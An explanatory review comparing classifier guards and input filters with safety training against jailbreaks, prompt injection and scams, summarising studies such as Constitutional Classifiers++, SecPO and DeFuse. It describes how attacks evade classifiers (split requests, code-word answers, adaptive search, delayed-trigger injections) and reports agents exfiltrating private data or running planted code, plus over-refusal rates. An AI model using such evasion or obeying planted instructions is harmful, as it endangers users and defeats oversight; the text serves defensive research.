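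The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The commonly cited increases, 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic and 23.7% in computation, are for a second version. Sharma and colleagues tested that version with automated attacks about chemical weapons, and it refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without classifiers. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

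Claude's own safety training blocked only 14% of these attacks. The test directly measured what the classifiers added to a trained model, but Sharma and colleagues did not compare the classifiers with further training of the model.

### Reading the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first generation of these classifiers. Some attacks scatter a forbidden request across a long, harmless-looking text for the model to put together. An input classifier can miss these because the request only becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer. Other attacks get the model to answer in code words, which an output classifier can't interpret without seeing the request. Both kinds of attack also make the model less capable. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of advanced science from 74% to 49% in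 one case and 32% in the other.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request, then keeps reassessing the whole exchange as the answer grows. It needed no special training because their existing input classifier also worked well in this role.

Paid attackers then tried to get eight forbidden questions answered. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries.

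With so few successes, that drop could be luck. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. But the time the attackers needed also suggests an improvement. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours.

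The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the separate classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier that needs about three times as much computation. About 10% of traffic reaches the second stage, so the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much computation as running the larger classifier on everything. Frequent false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because an alarm leads only to a second check. With newer models and more efficient software, the cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier.

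Attackers in the paid programme made 569,000 queries to the cascade and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, none of them universal. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but needed automated tools and much effort. A paid programme can therefore miss attacks that more determined experts would find. In its 2025 report on safeguards for its more dangerous models, Anthropic describes the classifiers as a way to increase the time and skill that a jailbreak requires. The company supplements them with bounties, monitoring of forums and black markets, and rapid-response plans.

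The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a contains the protected model's activations from all its layers, and w and b are learned numbers. The probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. During training, they average the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one unusual token can't condemn a whole answer.

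The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier).

In a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, combining a probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe's scores were less closely related to the classifier's than a second external classifier's scores were, which helps explain the gain. However, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

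The table compares the four systems.

| System | Computation relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

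The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation of running Claude Opus 4. Attackers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The rows are only roughly comparable because the systems guarded different Claude models and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments between rounds.

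Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the separate classifiers rebuilt for the later study had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new design. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

All these systems leave the protected model's weights unchanged, so their results support the case for an external guard over retraining. They provide much less evidence about filtering the input alone, because the attack results apply to each system as a whole. The two attacks that prompted the redesign worked partly because the original classifiers judged requests and answers separately.

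### Filters around other models

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether publicly available filters also stop jailbreaks. The study applied six filters to seven models, using 417 harmful requests and ten kinds of attack. Most of the filters checked both the prompt and the answer. The table shows results for Llama Guard protecting Mistral-7B.

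| Attack | Success without a filter | Prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (a model refines the prompt) | 98% | 87% | 69% | 8% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and invented scenarios) | 85% | 85% | 87% | 7% |
| DrAttack (splits up the request) | 67% | 58% | 31% | 26% |
| CodeChameleon (disguises the request as code) | 42% | 43% | 74% | 20% |

The last column includes attempts that the model answered harmlessly, so the attacks' actual success rate with the filter may be lower. Checking only the input can miss disguised attacks. Llama Guard flagged 43% of CodeChameleon's prompts but 74% of the answers, where the disguise helped less. For DrAttack, it flagged a larger share of the prompts than of the answers.

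Xin and colleagues also tested the filters on requests without jailbreaks, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. Llama Guard flagged 6% of the harmless requests, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, flagged 14%. PromptGuard flagged all of them, so its near-perfect detection of attacks doesn't show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. These false positive rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests touched on subjects such as the history of bomb technology. Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds per conversation, whereas o3 took about seven seconds and cost a cent.

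The filters did much worse against an attacker who took them into account. With OpenAI's moderation filter in place, TAP succeeded 28.4% of the time when it ignored the filter. When Xin and colleagues changed TAP to keep searching until the answer also passed the filter, it succeeded 88.3% of the time, not far below the 97.6% it achieved with no filter. They conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort needed for jailbreaking, but in this test the average number of search rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4, a small increase for an automated attack.

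Guards can also fail against attacks spread over several turns. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested guards on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine attacks. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict, did best on average. Across the attacks other than X-Teaming, which is multi-turn, it cut the average success rate from about 15% to under 4%. But X-Teaming succeeded 91% of the time without a guard and 92% with GuardReasoner, and no guard brought its success rate below 64%.

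Several of these guards came in two versions, one that read only the prompt and one that also read the answer. With WildGuard, reading the answer cut false positives on harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts from over 10% to under 5%, but the average attack success rate was slightly higher, at 15.8% compared with 14.3%. Reading the answer may therefore help legitimate users more than it improves security, at least when attackers aren't deliberately exploiting the gap between request and answer, as Anthropic's attackers were.

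Hong and colleagues tested nine defences on up to 11 models, but none of the defences relied on fine-tuning. Their crude input filter, which removes listed words and checks for phrases typical of refusals, cut attack success on commercial models from 26.6% to 9.9%, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 69 percentage points. PrimeGuard, which handles each request according to its estimated risk, did much better on open models. It cut attack success from 37.9% to 6.9% and lost only 4 points of accuracy, although it lost 10 to 12 points on open-ended tasks. Judged by attack success alone, the crude filter would have looked almost as good as PrimeGuard. With RPO, attack success rose to 41.2% by the main judge's scores, but a second judge's scores showed no clear effect.

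How well an input-side defence works can also depend on how the model was trained. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing the input reduced attack success on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral-7B the rate was 50% without paraphrasing and 60% with it. The Mistral figures are provisional and come from a simple rule-based judge, but they fit Jain and colleagues' earlier finding that paraphrasing mostly restores refusals the model can already make.

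### Added text and training on the same models

Few studies test both kinds of intervention on the same models. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) comes close, testing three runtime methods and six that retrain the model. It used four reasoning models, 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The runtime methods insert safety reminders into the model's chain of thought, so they resemble annotation but are not input filters.

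The table shows two input-side methods, SafePath and SafeRemind, and two weight-side methods, STAR-1 and RAPO. SafePath puts a short reminder at the start of the reasoning, and SafeRemind inserts reminders where the model seems about to commit to a decision. STAR-1 fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety rules. RAPO trains it to prefer reasoning whose safety analysis is proportionate to the risk. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model answered, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts it refused, both rounded.

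| Method | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Phi-4-reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 6 | 71 / 21 | 47 / 39 | 27 / 45 |
| SafePath (added text) | 68 / 14 | 31 / 49 | 32 / 72 | 23 / 49 |
| SafeRemind (added text) | 81 / 11 | 33 / 45 | 33 / 70 | 21 / 49 |
| STAR-1 (training) | 41 / 46 | 39 / 50 | 36 / 45 | 72 / 15 |
| RAPO (training) | 35 / 35 | 18 / 50 | 55 / 53 | 44 / 68 |

Neither approach is consistently better. On Phi, STAR-1 led to slightly more harmful answers than SafePath but far fewer refusals of harmless requests. On Olmo, RAPO achieved a much lower attack success rate than SafePath at nearly the same level of over-refusal. On GPT-OSS, STAR-1 raised the attack success rate from 27% to 72%, apparently by undoing the model's existing caution, and RAPO increased both attack success and over-refusal. The reminders changed GPT-OSS only slightly. Training can thus help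 or harm more than added text can, and a method that helps one model may harm another.

Almost every reduction in attack success came with more refusals of harmless requests. Ri and colleagues attribute this to how early refusal is determined. A linear probe at the first token of the reasoning could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse, and the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. This supports the assumption behind activation consistency training that the decision largely precedes the chain of thought. It also suggests that the reminders mostly make refusal more likely and do little to improve how well models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

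The study used a fixed set of prompts, so its results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt. It also left out guard models. None of these studies tested an exchange classifier and a model with the best available safety training against the same attackers, so the strong results of Constitutional Classifiers do not prove that guards generally protect better than training.

### The case for training

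The main argument for weight-side training is that a guard covers only the harms its developers built it for, while a model's trained refusals apply in every conversation. The classifiers in Anthropic's red-teaming screened for content related to weapons of mass destruction and were not trained to recognise, for example, a request for a fraudulent invoice. Anthropic built separate cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, and its post on that model's safeguards lists the harms they are and are not designed to prevent. Against harms outside every classifier's scope, the only protections are the model's own training and any other safeguards the company has.

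Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) add in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that fine-tuning creates very little overhead per request. They also call it durable, since the model needs no outside help once it has learned to refuse. In their view, its main drawback is that developers have to repeat the work for each model, whereas many external guards can be moved between models.

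Circuit breakers failed completely in the adaptive tests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that weight-side protection is durable. RPO, an input-side method, did almost as badly. Further fine-tuning can also remove trained refusals from a released model. The broad coverage of training is still valuable, because no developer can write a classifier for every possible harm. The evidence favours a guard for a narrow, well-defined danger on a hosted model, and training as the basic protection for everything else.

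Anthropic's 2026 releases suggest that low refusal rates are harder to maintain when the forbidden subject overlaps with ordinary work. When Fable 5's safety filters trigger, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The figure for the weapons classifiers was 0.05% of queries. These figures aren't equivalent, because a session can contain many queries and a fallback is less disruptive than a refusal, but Fable 5's filters affect many more users.

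In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic also says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless work, because the model's greater hacking ability requires a wider safety margin. A model's own refusals involve the same tradeoff. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

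## Which side protects better against prompt injection?

Defending against jailbreaks means judging what a request is for, because harmful and harmless requests both come from the user. A defense against prompt injection can also use the source of the text. The software that runs an email assistant can label which words the user typed and which came from a fetched message, and training can teach the model not to obey instructions in the fetched text.

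StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both relied on such labels and failed against adaptive attackers. SecPO, a training method published in October 2026, does far better. It also looks much stronger than any similarly tested input-side defence against instructions that take effect as soon as the model reads them, although this comparison uses results from different studies and models. Input-side detectors have the advantage against planted instructions that take effect only when a later event occurs.

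### Both kinds of defence on Gemini

Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 and then fine-tuned its successor, Gemini 2.5, to resist the same kinds of attack. In each test, the conversation contained a private detail such as a passport number, and the attacker's text had to make the assistant send that detail out through an email or a calendar entry. The attacker couldn't see the conversation, so one text had to work across many of them. Even so, with no defence, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded in over 70% of conversations in every setting, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

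Four of the defences changed the prompt. Spotlighting, paraphrasing and a description of injection attacks with examples helped only marginally, even against attacks built for the undefended model. A warning not to reveal private information worked much better. The description came before the untrusted text and the warning came after it. Shi and colleagues consider this the main difference between the two. The other four defences were classifiers. Three of them also read the model's response, so they were not purely input-side. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against the fourth, a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless text.

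To fine-tune Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful attacks on simulated conversations and paired each with a response that carried on with the user's task. To get these responses, they ran the model with the warning in place and kept the answers that ignored the injection. The training therefore partly transferred the warning's effect into the weights. It covered the email tool, and the team held out the calendar tool to test generalisation.

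The table shows adaptive attack success rates for undefended Gemini 2.0, then for the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic generate fluent text, while Beam Search adds random tokens.

| Attack | Email tool (in training) | Calendar tool (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

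Training stopped nearly all the random-token attacks, but fluent ones often still worked. A static test would have made the training look much more effective. On a fixed set of attacks built for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the set used tools that the training had not covered.

In the calendar test under TAP, the warning alone cut attack success on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 94.6%, and adding the warning to the fine-tuned model lowered it to 6.2%.

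The warning describes the exact harm that the test measures, so this result is weaker evidence for the input side than it appears. The warning could also stop a user from sending a passport number to a travel agent, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it hard to use in a real product. The two Gemini versions also differ in more than the fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability probably made it more responsive to fluent attacks, which would hide part of the benefit of training.

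### Harder goals for the training examples

Later work tried to improve the training examples. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) traces part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to injected tasks that have nothing to do with the user's. In one example, the user asks a true-or-false question about a weather forecast, and the injected task is a multiplication. The correct answer is "True" and the attacker's answer is "98", so the model can learn to reject "98" just because it is out of place. A real attacker might want an answer that fits the user's task, such as a recommendation for one product instead of another.

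LocalAlign starts with a model already trained with Meta-SecAlign. A language model then reads the task, the data and the correct answer, and writes a command that would lead to a similar but wrong answer, such as "False". The model being trained learns to prefer the correct answer to the wrong one, and training gives more weight to pairs whose answers are very similar. Gong and colleagues chose this approach after finding that a model trained with Meta-SecAlign gave higher probabilities to attackers' answers that were closer to the correct one. The correlation was −0.22, so closeness explains only a small part of the model's vulnerability.

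On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, handwritten attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7% of the time against LocalAlign. Adapting the attacks to the defence raised these rates to 56% and 9%. The adapted attacks used no automated optimisation, so they were much weaker than the search that broke Meta-SecAlign in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Gong and colleagues changed the attacker's goal because improving the attacker's wording seemed to require too much computing time. They estimate that running GCG throughout training would take 31,928 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning.

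### How SecPO changes the loss

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more efficient way to search for strong wording and changed the loss. SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign use DPO, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original on the same input. If that input contains an injection, the frozen copy is likely to follow it. Chen and colleagues argue that DPO therefore keeps the model close to insecure behaviour.

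They would rather compare it with an ideal model, which they call an oracle. If π* stands for the oracle's probabilities and π₀ for those of the original model, the oracle has to meet two requirements:

- Security: π*(y | injected input) = π*(y | clean input)
- Utility: π*(y | clean input) = π₀(y | clean input)

The first means that the oracle answers as if the injection were absent. The second means that it behaves like the original model when there is no attack. Together they give

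π*(y | injected input) = π₀(y | clean input).

Nobody has such an oracle, but the right-hand side is easy to compute. The developer makes each injected input by adding an attack to a clean one, so the original model can read the clean version. Putting this into the DPO loss gives

L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊ | injected) / π₀(y₊ | clean)) − log(π(y₋ | injected) / π₀(y₋ | clean)) ] ),

where y₊ is the answer to the user's task and y₋ is the answer the attacker wants. The only change from DPO is that the frozen model reads the clean input. Activation consistency training has the same aim, but matches activations instead of the probabilities of answers.

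An invented example shows why the change matters. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a log-probability of −20 and the attacker's answer −10 on the injected input, but −10 and −60 on the clean input. After some training, the new model gives −10 and −60 on the injected input too, so it now matches the oracle on these two answers. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 × [(−10 + 20) − (−60 + 10)] = 6. The strength of the next update is proportional to 1 − σ(6), or about 0.002, so DPO has almost stopped training on this example. The SecPO margin is 0.1 × [(−10 + 10) − (−60 + 60)] = 0, so the same factor is 0.5, as it was for DPO at the start of training.

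For a single example, the DPO and SecPO losses push the weights in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. SecPO pushes harder on examples where the injection strongly changed the original model's preference. In training runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

Chen and colleagues also prove that minimising the SecPO loss amounts to rewarding secure answers while keeping the model close to the oracle. The proof assumes that preferences follow a particular statistical model, but they do not show that their training pairs fit it, so the support for SecPO comes mainly from the experiments.

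### Searching for attacks during training

SecPO's training examples start out like Meta-SecAlign's, but a search based on PAIR then strengthens each injection:

1. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the injection.
2. The model in training answers each one.
3. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how far it followed the injection, and suggests improvements.
4. The attacker model uses this feedback to write the next versions.

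After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the highest-scoring version becomes the training input. The search always runs against the latest weights, as full adversarial training requires.

Chen and colleagues made this practical by running the requests for a whole batch of examples in parallel. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors, or 288 GPU-hours. That is about a hundredth of Gong and colleagues' estimate for GCG, although it leaves out the fees for the attacker and judge models. They then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, a model more than three times as large, in 7 hours on 8 processors. The Qwen run is not full adversarial training, because the search for attacks had targeted Llama.

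The main test used 1,024 examples from SEP, a benchmark in which a model has to follow the user's instruction and ignore a different instruction in the data. Genetic search (the method that Nasr and colleagues used) and TAP had up to 800 attempts per example. PISmith, a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack each defended model, had ten attempts. The table shows the share of examples on which at least one attempt succeeded.

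| Protected model and attack | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | DPO with searched attacks | SecPO with searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 100% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 100% | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 100% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 100% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
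| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

On Qwen, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 92.6% with Meta-SecAlign to 9.2% with SecPO. Both the searched attacks and the new loss contributed. On static attacks, the two defences performed almost equally well, at 2.9% and 1.8%. None of the three test attacks was used in training, but genetic search and TAP resemble PAIR in using a language model to reword the injection repeatedly. The PISmith results are therefore better evidence that the protection extends to unfamiliar attackers, despite fewer attempts.

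SecPO had little effect on ordinary performance. Qwen's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after.

The improvement carried over to agents, although the training examples contained no tool use. Chen and colleagues repeated Nasr and colleagues' search on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts at each. The attack success rate was 81.3% for the original Qwen model, 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% for SecPO. SecPO's 8.8% represents seven scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. The agents also used prompt sandwiching, so training alone did not produce this result. But Meta-SecAlign used it too, so the difference between the two comes from the training. The average cost of a successful attack also rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

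### What SecPO does not cover

SecPO depends on someone correctly labeling untrusted text for the model and on software that prevents attackers from forging the labels. Chen and colleagues also switched off Qwen's reasoning during training and testing. They did test SecOPD, a related training method for reasoning models, against their saved attacks. On DTaP, a large set of fixed attacks on agents, SecOPD cut the attack success rate from 48.4% to 15.5%. The attack success rate with SecPO and no reasoning was 7.6%.

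Many of the attacks that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the agent to repair a software environment, and a file in the project listed unrelated, insecure code as a requirement. The agent made the repair but also wrote and ran that code. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Chen and colleagues also expect attacks that contain no instructions, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install a malicious package. Training a model to ignore instructions in data offers no obvious protection against attacks of this kind.

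A defence can also ignore too much data. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do based on what it finds, and used it to test eight defences that predate SecPO. None combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Many had seemed effective on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed information from the environment, and the tasks in those benchmarks could be done without it.

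SecPO seems to avoid this problem, at least when the data supply facts and the user supplies the rule. One user asked the agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and buy a different pair if it was below 4.0. The agent found a rating of 3.2 and bought a better-rated pair within the budget. The SecPO model completed 43 of 60 such tasks, the same number as the original model. SecPO was not designed for cases where the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a setup guide. Chen and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to make a model follow only the instructions that fit the user's request.

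### Filters that clean the input

The closest input-side equivalent is a filter that removes the injection and leaves the rest of the text. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) proposes one that deletes a suspicious sentence along with any suspicious neighbours.

Researchers have tested two such filters against adaptive attacks on AgentDojo. DataFilter is a model trained to rewrite untrusted text without the injection, and PromptArmor uses a general language model to find and delete the injection. According to results that Chen and colleagues collected from earlier work, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, a genetic attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and 93% against PromptArmor, compared with 100% when there was no defense. The gap between these rates and SecPO's 8.8% is too large to dismiss, but its exact size means little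 because the protected models differ.

*SPILLWAY* (2026) cleans the text with fixed rules instead of a model. The rules remove forged conversation markers and passages that address the agent about its task. They also remove claims that a payee's account has changed, which is unusual because such a claim may contain no instruction. This gives *SPILLWAY* some protection against a kind of deception that SecPO's training doesn't target, but only where someone has written a rule for it.

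Rules can't anticipate every wording, however. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers trying to extract secrets from a model routinely found phrasings that its input filters missed. Filters can also damage the data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studies attackers who imitate the punctuation that separates data fields. To stop them, a filter has to remove so many characters that it also corrupts web addresses and file paths. In the paper's tests, this filtering lowered attack success but made the model much less useful.

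### Planted instructions that wait

In the attacks described so far, the model acts on an injection as soon as it reads it. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injections that tell the agent to act only after a later event, such as the user saying thank you. They wrote 896 pairs of attacks, each with an immediate and a delayed version of the same goal, and tested both versions in the same two-turn conversation. In the first turn, the agent did a harmless task and read the attacker's text. In the second, the user sent a harmless message that served as the delayed attack's trigger.

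Across seven undefended models, the immediate version succeeded 2.4% of the time on average and the delayed version 16.5%. The difference was largest for xAI's Grok 4.20, which never carried out the immediate version but carried out the delayed one in 34.2% of cases. Ordinary ways of ending a conversation were the most effective triggers. The immediate attacks had the same second turn and none succeeded in it, so the extra turn does not explain the delayed version's higher success rate.

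Training against immediate injections gave only partial protection against delayed ones. In a larger test with 2,002 pairs, Meta-SecAlign-70B cut the success rate of immediate attacks from 18.7% to zero. For delayed attacks, it cut the rate from 27.5% to 11.8%, and every remaining success came in the second turn.

Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to the channel each message arrives through. Meta-SecAlign learned to ignore instructions in a data field it has just received. By the second turn, the planted instruction is part of the conversation history, and the newest message is a genuine user message in the trusted channel. The model does what that message appears to call for, which the planted rule has already determined.

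Further training helped only a little. Szczepaniak and colleagues continued Meta-SecAlign's training with DPO on 1,200 two-turn examples in which the preferred response ignored the planted instruction. The attack success rate fell from 11.8% to 9.6% at best, then rose to 10.4% by the end of the run. This is weak evidence against training in general, because the examples were few and had not been strengthened by search. SecPO has not been tested this way. A model that behaved as if the injection were absent would also ignore it a turn later, but SecPO's training examples contain only a single turn.

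Detectors have an advantage here because they can examine the text before the instruction becomes part of the history. DeFuse, Szczepaniak and colleagues' detector, divides a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, scores each with a small classifier, and blocks the document if the highest score passes a threshold. This takes about a millisecond. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless tool outputs, DeFuse cut the success rate of delayed attacks from 34.3% to 3.0%. The starting rate is higher than in the Meta-SecAlign test because the researchers excluded episodes that exceeded the model's context limit.

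A 5% false positive rate is high for an agent. If errors are independent, an agent that reads ten harmless tool outputs has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. DeFuse was much less useful at a target false positive rate of 1%. It gave so many harmless texts nearly the maximum score that the only workable threshold flagged 0.1% of them, and 25.8% of attacks succeeded. Two existing detectors did better at about 1% after retraining on delayed injections. The attack success rate fell from 22.7% to 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2, and from 31.7% to 8.1% with PIGuard.

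Against immediate injections, Meta-SecAlign did better instead. It let none succeed, while the retrained Prompt Guard 2 let through 12.9% and PIGuard 8.0%. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the wording of delayed instructions explains both results, because phrasing a command as a future condition gets it past the model's training but also makes the sentence longer and easier for a classifier to recognise.

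An attacker could respond to DeFuse by rewording the condition, which Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test. Meta-SecAlign's good results on static attacks did not hold up against an adaptive search, and the 3.0% for DeFuse may not either.

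## Which side works better against fraud?

A detector for planted instructions can look for orders addressed to the assistant, which an email has little reason to contain, but a scam may contain no orders or forbidden words. Fraud also raises three separate problems. A language model may have to spot scams aimed at people, refuse to help fraudsters write them, and avoid falling for them when it spends money as an agent.

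Most of the evidence on input-side and weight-side interventions against fraud is about spotting scams. Looking up known scams and fine-tuning on scam messages both help, but the closest comparisons on shared data don't show which helps more. For agents, a one-sentence warning in the prompt greatly reduces deception, but the study that measured this did not test training.

### Why the text of a message is not enough

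Showing that a message is a scam often requires facts that are not in the message. A text that asks for a delivery fee is genuine if the link belongs to the courier and the recipient has ordered something. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages from Reddit, image searches and paid contributors. They labelled 802 of these "Uncertain", meaning that even experts could not judge them without further information, such as the sender's address. A lookup can supply such facts if it fetches the right ones, but training on wording cannot.

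Scammers can also remove suspicious wording. Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Scam Shield*, give the example of a clumsy message offering $5,000 a month for part-time bookkeeping. The rewritten version keeps the salary and the contact address but has a neutral, professional tone and no deadline, so it could pass for an ordinary job advertisement.

Genuine messages can look like scams because banks write urgently about suspicious payments. A false alarm may block a real payment or lead a customer to ignore a real warning.

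### Looking up known scams

The detector in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* first uses ChatGPT-4 to extract a message's intent, tone, urgency and requested action. It uses these features to fetch confirmed scams and relevant company policies, then produces a score and an explanation. If an email asks an employee to send a supplier's payment to a new bank account, a policy that requires a phone call before any change of account would be grounds for flagging the email, however well written it is.

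In the experiment, the store held only scam messages, labelled with warning signs such as threats to lock an account. The test set mixed synthetic scams with legitimate messages. Retrieval cut the false positive rate from 17.2% to 3.5%, but the share of missed scams fell only from 7.3% to 5.8%. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) similarly found, in a test with 500 examples, that retrieval reduced false positives for every model and that the models had already caught most of the phishing without it. Retrieval therefore seems to help mainly by making a model that flags too many messages better at telling scams from legitimate ones.

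The ChatGPT-4 experiment is weak evidence about real scammers. It included no adversarial rewriting and no separate test on new kinds of scam, and the paper does not give the number of messages. The published samples from the store include two warnings about an unauthorised charge that are identical except for a closing tag. If the test messages came from similar templates, the search would often have found near copies.

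### Training on scam messages

Scam Shield combines four small conventional classifiers with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. If all four classifiers agree on a message, the system accepts their answer. Otherwise, the Llama model classifies it. The training set has 20,000 messages, divided evenly among ordinary scams, adversarial scams and harmless messages. Chang and colleagues expanded it from 5,000 originals by swapping in synonyms, deleting words and reordering sentences, and had a language model rewrite scams to sound more legitimate.

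On a test set that included rewritten scams, Llama was 59% accurate with a few examples in its prompt and 87% accurate after fine-tuning. Adding the four classifiers raised this to 90%. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 78% with examples in its prompt. However, the rewrites were fixed in advance and came from an earlier dataset by members of the same team, so the test does not cover a scammer who keeps rewriting until a message gets through. The full system caught 98% of loan scams but only 73% of romance scams, which rely more on emotional manipulation than on talk of money.

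One of the small classifiers, a nearest-neighbour classifier, did surprisingly well, with 86% accuracy. It labels a message according to the most similar messages in its training set, which amounts to retrieval without a language model. The paper does not make clear whether the 86% and Llama's 87% come from the same test set. If they do, looking up similar cases was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning.

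Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, fine-tuned small models on data mostly from the Korean National Police. On 150 test samples, fine-tuning raised message-classification scores by an average of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the task was to sort messages already known to be scams into seven types, such as fake job offers and illegal loans, so this large gain is only weak evidence that fine-tuning improves scam detection.

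A separate test on conversations did measure detection. Of 1,426 harmless conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 351 as scams, GPT-4o flagged 38, and the two best fine-tuned models flagged four each. The commercial models had received no examples. The scam calls and harmless conversations also came from different sources, so the fine-tuned models may have partly learned to recognise the source. Another fine-tuned model, Llama 8B, did no better than Gemini, classifying 86% of conversations correctly compared with Gemini's 87%.

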